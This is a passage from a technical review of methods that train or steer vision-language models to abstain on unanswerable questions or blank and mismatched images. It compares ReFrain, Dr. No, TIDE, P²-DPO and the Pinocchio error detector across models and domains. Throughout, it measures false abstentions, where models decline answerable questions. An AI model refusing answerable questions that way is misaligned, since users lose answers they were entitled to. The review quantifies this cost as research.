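The published precision and recall imply that Rep2Act abstained on about 130 of the 150 unanswerable test questions and wrongly declined about 20 of the 150 answerable ones. If the original model answered all the answerable questions, as the open models did on average, it abstained on about 20 of the unanswerable ones. In that case, training added about 110 correct abstentions and about 20 false ones. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than a point, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the false abstentions.

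Using a classifier to force a refusal can also produce a bad explanation. When its probe found no support, an earlier method began the response with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and had the frozen model finish the sentence. It made the right decision 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its responses had correct content, compared with 30.0% for the original model.

### Limiting the loss of correct answers

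Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, treats lost answers as a budget. The aim is to get as many correct abstentions as possible while losing at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers that the model previously got right, measured against all answerable questions. The method, ReFrain, has three steps:

1. A linear probe reads the scores the model gives to every possible first token and estimates whether the question is answerable.
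2. Software finds the highest threshold that stays within the budget on a separate calibration set.
3. Below that threshold, "none of the above" replaces the model's answer. Otherwise the answer stays the same.

ReFrain can therefore withhold a correct answer but cannot correct a wrong one. Zhang compared it with other methods that started from the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable multiple-choice questions. EmbLoRA, an earlier method, trains an adapter and adds a signal from CLIP about how well the image and text match.

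| Method | Correct abstentions | Correct answers lost | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, zero budget | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Supervised abstention training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's probe, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

EmbLoRA lost 62 previously correct answers on answerable questions, but it corrected enough others to offset most of that loss, so accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

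As the methods abstain more, they lose more answers for each additional correct abstention. ReFrain with the 0.5% budget gained about 980 correct abstentions and lost eight answers. Supervised training gained about 680 more correct abstentions but lost another 132 answers, a gain of about five abstentions per lost answer. Going from there to the probe's default threshold gained about 240 more and lost another 158 answers, a gain of only 1.5 per lost answer.

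The budget applies to the calibration questions, so the loss on new questions can exceed it. With a budget of 1%, the actual loss was 1.24%. A budget of zero gives a narrow guarantee. The threshold then can't exceed the lowest score of any correct answer in the 183 calibration groups of images, so a new group can lose a correct answer only if that answer scores even lower. If the groups are alike, the chance of this is at most 1 in 184.

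In a later test on new science diagrams, ReFrain lost none of 836 correct answers at either budget. With the 0.5% budget, it abstained on 66.1% of the unanswerable questions. Supervised training abstained on 71.0%, lost four correct answers and corrected five errors, so it was arguably the better choice on this test.

Much of ReFrain's advantage may come from reading the options instead of the image. The unanswerable questions either lack a correct option, have options that don't fit the question, or come with the wrong image. He and Chen found that a classifier given no image could identify the unanswerable questions in MM-UPD, the benchmark that introduced these three types, with 90.2% accuracy. Abstaining without using the image is legitimate when the options don't fit the question, but it doesn't show that the model checks the image. When the image was wrong in the later test, ReFrain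 abstained correctly only 33.7% of the time, compared with 49.4% for supervised training.

### Steering the model towards abstention

Another approach changes the internal vectors while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal vector down into a few active features out of a large set. They looked for features that were more active when LLaVA-1.6-7B correctly abstained and others that were more active when it correctly answered. They then added the first kind and subtracted the second:

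$$\tilde h = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C).$$

Here $h$ is the internal vector, $v_A$ is the sum of three abstention features, $v_C$ is the sum of three answering features, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The gate $g$, between 0 and 1, weakens the change when the abstention features are inactive.

UNK-VQA includes some questions that researchers altered to be unanswerable. On this dataset, steering with the autoencoder's sparse features raised correct abstentions from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%, a gain of about 2.9 points of abstention for each point of accuracy lost. Instructing the model to abstain raised correct abstentions to 93.8% but lowered accuracy to 6.1%, a gain of 1.9 points for each point lost. Steering the raw vectors without the autoencoder gained 2.7 points for each point lost, so the sparse features added little.

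The method worked less well when the right answer was missing from the options. It raised correct abstentions on those questions from 32.3% to 40.9%. Rejecting answers with low token probabilities reached 78.7% but reduced accuracy much more. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that such questions depend more on checking the list of options than on noticing a mismatch with the image.

Suresh and colleagues also steered their three models along a single direction, which raised refusals by 1 to 15 points, while a random direction had no such effect. The models refused none of 704 requests to describe an image, but this control is as narrow as the one used for training.

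### When unanswerable inputs are rare

About half the questions in these tests, and three quarters of the inputs in TIDE's test, were unanswerable. The share is probably much lower in ordinary use, which changes how many answers a user would lose for each correct abstention gained. The last column gives an estimate of that number, assuming 1% of inputs are unanswerable.

| Method | Correct abstentions gained per 100 unanswerable inputs | Answers lost per 100 answerable inputs | Answers lost per abstention gained |
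|---|---|---|---|
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 19 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Zhang's supervised abstention training | 33 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Rep2Act | 73 | 13 to 14 | 18 to 19 |
| TIDE | 36 | 12 | 34 |
| Dr. No on UNK-VQA | 17 | 6.0 | 35 |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and questions differ. TIDE's figures measure mirages avoided and false abstentions added, averaged over its three kinds of bad image. Some of the answers that TIDE and Rep2Act withheld would have been wrong anyway.

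Whether 34 false abstentions for each avoided mirage is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as does the choice of confidence threshold for answering. That ratio might be acceptable in radiology, where a confident report on the wrong patient's X-ray could do serious harm and a false abstention only sends the image to a doctor. It would be unacceptable in an app that identifies plants. A developer would also need to know how often users submit blank, damaged or mismatched images, which none of these studies measured.

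## Transfer to other models, domains and perturbations

A developer who wants to use one of these methods rarely has the same base model and kind of images as the researchers who tested it. Papers often call a method "transferable" or "general", but they use these words for four different claims.

| What carries over | What is new | What a test has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The training recipe | The base model | Repeat the training on several base models |
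| The preference pairs | The base model | Train a model on another model's pairs and on its own |
| A separate trained component | The model whose answers it handles | Apply the component unchanged to unseen models |
| The trained model | The domain or the perturbation | Test on domains or perturbations left out of training |

Evidence for one kind of transfer is not evidence for the others. For example, a training recipe could work on every base model and still leave each trained model unable to handle a kind of perturbation missing from its training data.

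### Why trained weights stay with their model

Developers can't directly copy a trained low-rank adapter or soft prompt into a different model, because the adapter's matrices are sized for particular layers and the prompt's vectors have a particular length. For example, AnchorPrompt's vectors for Qwen2.5-Omni have 3,584 numbers each, while the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 uses vectors of 5,120.

Matching sizes wouldn't be enough, because a given position in a vector has no fixed meaning across networks. Suppose one network is a copy of another, except that the entries of its internal vectors are in a different order. If the original vector is $h$, the copy has $Ph$, where $P$ does the reordering. With the weight matrix changed from $W$ to $WP^{-1}$, both networks compute the same output, $Wh$. Adding the same adapter $BA$ to both gives

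$$(W + BA)h = Wh + BAh, \qquad (WP^{-1} + BA)Ph = Wh + BAPh.$$

If a network is copied with its internal units in a different order, the copy behaves identically to the original, but an adapter trained on the original acts on shuffled numbers in the copy and makes the wrong correction. Separately trained networks differ by much more than a reordering. An adapter may still work on a closely related model, such as another fine-tuned version of the same base model, but for a different architecture the developer has to train a new one.

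### P²-DPO on newer base models

Zhang and colleagues also applied P²-DPO, which trains a model on pairs made from its own answers, to two newer models. The table compares its results with those of DPO on human-corrected pairs, all in percentages.

| Base model | HallusionBench accuracy, untrained | DPO | P²-DPO | AMBER Hal, untrained | DPO | P²-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.2 | 51.3 | 55.6 | 36.4 | 34.5 | 26.7 |
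| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.1 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.0 | 62.6 | 65.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 |

P²-DPO raised HallusionBench accuracy by 7.5 points on LLaVA, 0.5 on the smaller Qwen model (3B) and 4.2 on the larger one. The larger Qwen model started with the highest accuracy but gained far more than the smaller one, so the gains don't consistently shrink as models get stronger. Errors fell by 14% on LLaVA and 11% on the larger Qwen model, but only 1% on the smaller one.

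HallusionBench has 1,129 questions, so the 3B model's gain amounts to six questions. DPO on human pairs gained the 3B model 11 questions and the 7B model 18, which is not a large difference. The two models differed mainly in how much the self-made pairs helped, since P²-DPO gained the 7B model 47 questions. The method relies on the model's attention to find the relevant region and on its answers about that region, so a smaller model may produce worse pairs. Settings may also suit one model better than another. With one result for each base model, some of the pattern could be chance.

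Both Qwen models still gained less than LLaVA. Qwen's developers may already have trained them against hallucination, which would leave fewer easy errors to remove. DPO's effects can differ even between models of similar age and size. In Suresh and colleagues' experiments, training on the same refusal data raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by 54 points and InternVL3-8B's by less than five.

### TIDE on ten base models

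In a broader test, Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE, their method for teaching a model to decline blank or wrong images, to ten base models without adjusting the settings for any of them. TIDE uses no preference pairs, so the test supports preference training only by analogy.

In the table, the mirage rate is the share of blank and wrong images for which the model answered as if the image supported the question. Accuracy is measured on valid images. Ranges cover runs with different random seeds, and all figures are percentages.

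| Base model | Mirages before | Mirages after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (4 runs) | 45.0 | 5.5–14.4 | 47.0 | 45.7–52.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 15.3 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B (2 runs) | 60.3 | 5.4–13.4 | 49.8 | 45.3–52.0 |
| Aya-Vision-8B | 68.1 | 18.1 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.9 | 11.8 | 49.5 | 49.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.4 | 16.9 | 46.0 | 46.9 |
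| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 70.6 | 12.2 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| InternVL3-8B (2 runs) | 70.7 | 2.9–13.5 | 52.9 | 35.9–49.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.0 | 16.5 | 55.8 | 54.6 |
| Idefics3-8B | 88.2 | 16.0 | 45.4 | 41.0 |

Mirages fell sharply on every model, including Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which processes the image through separate attention layers instead of placing it in the token sequence. Ahmed and colleagues had seen 712 of the 1,000 test questions during earlier development. On the other 288, mirage rates after training were between 2.0% and 12.0%, so familiarity with the test doesn't explain the result.

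How much a model's mirage rate fell had little to do with its accuracy. Before training, InternVL3.5-8B was the most accurate of the ten models but had the second-highest mirage rate, so it had a lot of room to improve. LLaVA-NeXT was the least accurate and had one of the lowest mirage rates. All the models ended with mirage rates below about 18%, so those that started with the highest rates improved most.

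Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, TIDE reduced the mirage rate less in larger models. Before TIDE, the rates were 45.0% at 7 billion parameters, 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. After TIDE, they were 9.4% (averaged over the four runs), 10.5% and 10.1%. The rate therefore fell by 36 points in the smallest model and 18 in the largest, but the larger models were no better than the smallest after training. For all ten base models in the table, the remaining mirages were most common with wrong images from the same domain.

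Two runs on InternVL3-8B differed only in their random seed, but one falsely abstained on 6.2% of valid images and the other on 44.3%. This gap explains most of the 14-point difference in their accuracy. Seven of the ten models had only one run, so a low accuracy in the table may reflect an unlucky seed rather than a poor fit between the model and the method.

The better order for TIDE's two stages also depended on the model. Reversing them left Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a mirage rate between 50.9% and 57.6%, higher than before training. On Gemma-3-12B, the reversed order worked slightly better than the original. Testing only the reversed order on Qwen could therefore lead a developer to conclude that the method fails on that model.

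### Training one model on another's pairs

Researchers often reuse preference data but usually don't test what is lost by doing so. Qiu and colleagues trained three LLaVA models on the same 180,000 pairs from the BPO dataset, whose rejected answers either were generated from weakened images or contain inserted errors. Plain DPO on these pairs reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions containing a hallucination from 54.7% to 43.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 56.3% to 39.0% for the 13B version, and from 41.3% to 34.3% for the newer LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

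The same data reduced general ability by very different amounts. On SEED-Bench, a test of general image understanding, accuracy fell by 8.3 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 14.0 for the 13B version and 2.1 for OneVision. Qiu and colleagues' method, DA-DPO, raises $\beta$ for pairs whose two answers are easy to tell apart, so training changes the model less on those pairs. It cut the losses to 1.3, 6.1 and 0.2 points. The differences between models can't be attributed to the base model alone, because OneVision's training changed all the weights at a lower learning rate, while the LLaVA-1.5 models used adapters. None of the three models was also trained on pairs of its own, so the results don't show how much harm comes from reusing pairs.

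*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. Its method, HalluVL-DPO, targets questions with a false premise, such as what logo is on a batter's baseball cap when he isn't wearing one. For most of its preference pairs, the model answers questions about computer-generated images after receiving hints about which objects are present. A correct hint helps produce the preferred answer, and a false hint helps produce the rejected one.

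Two models, each trained on its own preference pairs, learned to reject most false premises. On HalluScope, the method's accompanying benchmark, the rate of correct rejection rose from 5.9% to 83.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 58.0% to 80.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B. As with TIDE, the weaker model gained far more, and both ended at about the same level. The training also made the models accept fewer true premises. On another benchmark, the share accepted fell from 100% to 75.5% for LLaVA and from 88.0% to 75.3% for Qwen.

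Khayatan and colleagues then trained each model on the other's pairs. Both models still improved on their untrained versions. LLaVA's pairs were less effective than Qwen's own at teaching Qwen to reject false premises, though they left its ability to recognise objects largely intact. Qwen's pairs had a stronger effect on LLaVA's handling of false premises but lowered its accuracy on simple questions about which objects were present. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that a model's own pairs tend to work best, which agrees with the earlier evidence that on-policy answers are easier to learn.

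Familiarity may not be the whole reason. A model that ignores a hint produces a poor pair, and LLaVA, which accepted nearly every false premise before training, may have produced more of them. Its pairs could have been less useful to Qwen because they were worse. LLaVA also had much more room to improve, so the effects in the two directions aren't directly comparable. Filtering both datasets with the same outside checker before swapping them would help separate the effects of quality and familiarity.

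### A separate model that predicts errors

A component that works from a model's inputs and outputs avoids the problem of incompatible weights. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trains one to estimate whether another model's answer is correct. The component is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that receives the question, any image and the answer, and scores two tokens, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". The estimated probability that the answer is correct is $\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the score for "correct" minus the score for "incorrect".

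Pinocchio was trained on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 20 benchmarks, 11 of them with images. Its AUROC was 0.862 on the same seven models' answers to new questions. On answers from 13 models absent from the training data, its AUROC averaged 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Pinocchio's training. Some of the 13 models, such as Mistral-7B, are text-only, so the average doesn't measure transfer on image questions.

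Part of Pinocchio's success comes from recognising hard questions. To remove that advantage, Hayes and colleagues took 397 questions that some of the seven models got right and others got wrong, and ranked the answers within each question. The AUROC was 0.726, still well above the 0.5 that question difficulty alone would give.

Transfer to unseen models depended on including answers from weaker models in the training data. A detector trained only on answers from the four strongest models had an average AUROC of 0.649 on 11 unseen models. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini, which enlarged the training set by less than a quarter, raised the average to 0.778, and adding two more models raised it to 0.814. Strong models make fewer mistakes and perhaps different ones, so a detector trained only on their answers may not recognise the errors of weaker models.

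The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. On four unseen open models, ECE was 0.259, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for the models in training. Hayes and colleagues fixed most of this by fitting two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to 100 graded answers from each new model and using

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(as + b).$$

ECE fell to 0.076. As long as $a$ is positive, this correction leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so AUROC stays the same.

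Pinocchio can flag an error but can't supply a better answer. To limit errors to at most 10% of released answers, a developer could release only 27% to 35% of the answers from the three models in that test. Since about half of the answers were right, this policy would withhold roughly half of the correct ones. Pinocchio would also be poorly suited to evaluating a model trained to abstain, because Hayes and colleagues labelled every refusal in the training data as incorrect. A model that rightly declined to read a blank image might therefore get a low score.

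It could, however, help make preference data. Hayes and colleagues used its scores to pick pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and 88.8% of the pairs they picked had one of each. They didn't train a model on these pairs.

For mismatched images, Ahmed and colleagues tested a simpler component, SigLIP, on all ten base models. They had used this image-text model to reject bad inputs for Qwen2.5-VL. At a strict threshold, it reduced mirages to between 5.6% and 8.3% on every model, with false abstentions between 24.9% and 34.7%. SigLIP transfers almost automatically because it compares the image with the question and never uses the base model's answer. But the base model still answers everything that SigLIP accepts, with its usual mistakes. When SigLIP's threshold was set to match TIDE's rate of false abstention, TIDE had clearly fewer mirages in 9 of 13 comparisons, and SigLIP had clearly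 fewer in one.

### New domains and new kinds of bad image

TIDE's training data cover ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents. Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one domain left out at a time, three times per domain, and tested each resulting model on the omitted domain. The mirage rate fell in all 30 runs. It averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full method trained on all ten domains. X-rays were the hardest domain, probably because a wrong X-ray looks much like the right one.

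Training also reduced the mirage rate on MMStar, a benchmark of general questions about images that was not used in training. The rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy on valid images barely changed, from 56.3% to 56.7%. This is good evidence of transfer to new subject matter but weaker evidence of transfer to new perturbations, because the bad inputs were again blank images and images that didn't match the question.

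Versions of the second stage trained with only some kinds of bad image give better evidence on perturbations. The table shows mirage rates, in percent, for each kind.

| Training images | Blank | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, different domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid only | 100 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| Valid and blank | 0 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Valid and different-domain | 67.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Valid and same-domain | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 |
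| Valid and both wrong kinds | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 |

Training a model to reject blank images hardly helped it reject wrong ones, but training on wrong images transferred better. Training on wrong images from the same domain taught the model to reject images from other domains at least as well as training on those directly. Training on both kinds of wrong image removed most blank-image mirages, even though the training data contained no blank images. This is probably because hard mismatches force the model to compare the image with the question, which also works on easier cases.

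This suggests that developers should train on the hardest bad inputs they expect, but one result from Ahmed and colleagues complicates this advice. They kept the blank images but replaced the two chosen kinds of wrong image with random images from the training set. The mirage rate on same-domain images was then 16.2%, about the same as the full method's 17.0%. An image drawn at random from ten domains sometimes comes from the same domain, so a varied set may be enough.

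TIDE did not measurably improve accuracy on HallusionBench, which was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after (95% confidence interval for the difference, −3.0 to +4.3 points). This isn't surprising, because HallusionBench tests whether a model can interpret tricky images correctly, and learning to refuse bad inputs doesn't teach that. P²-DPO, which trains the model to use visual detail, raised the same base model's score on HallusionBench, but nobody has tested whether the trained model would decline a blank image. AnchorPrompt's gains on unfamiliar audio perturbations were mostly small, and they were gains in answer stability, so they don't show whether the model would abstain either.

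### Evidence on the largest models

*Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026) provides the best evidence that preference training works in models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Xu trained a vision model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, first with supervised fine-tuning and then on roughly 50,000 to 120,000 preference pairs. The rejected answers in these pairs contained small, plausible errors or accepted a false premise.

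Three language models compared the trained model's answers with the base model's on about 839 test cases. They preferred the trained model in 33% to 38% of cases and the base model in 25% to 32%, and rated most of the rest as ties. When they chose a winner, it was the trained model 54% to 57% of the time. Fewer hallucinations may explain only part of this modest gain, because the training also favoured longer, more detailed answers, which model judges often rate higher. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the preference pairs from that of the fine-tuning before them.

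Xu also compared the model with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash on a small set of difficult pictures. In one, the trained model declined to identify a blurry insect, while both commercial models named a species or type. Xu chose the examples to illustrate particular failures, so they can't show which model hallucinates less in general. Both companies have since released stronger models.

Tests without images also leave it unclear how newer commercial models behave. Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from 4,751 questions and put them to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At least one model answered correctly on 46.1% of all the questions and 61.0% of the multiple-choice ones. Five models guessing independently would have reached 69.9% on the multiple-choice questions, so the 61.0% is no sign that the models knew the answers.

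None of these studies compares a frontier model before and after preference training on images. Outside researchers can rarely make that comparison because it requires both sets of weights, which the companies don't release.
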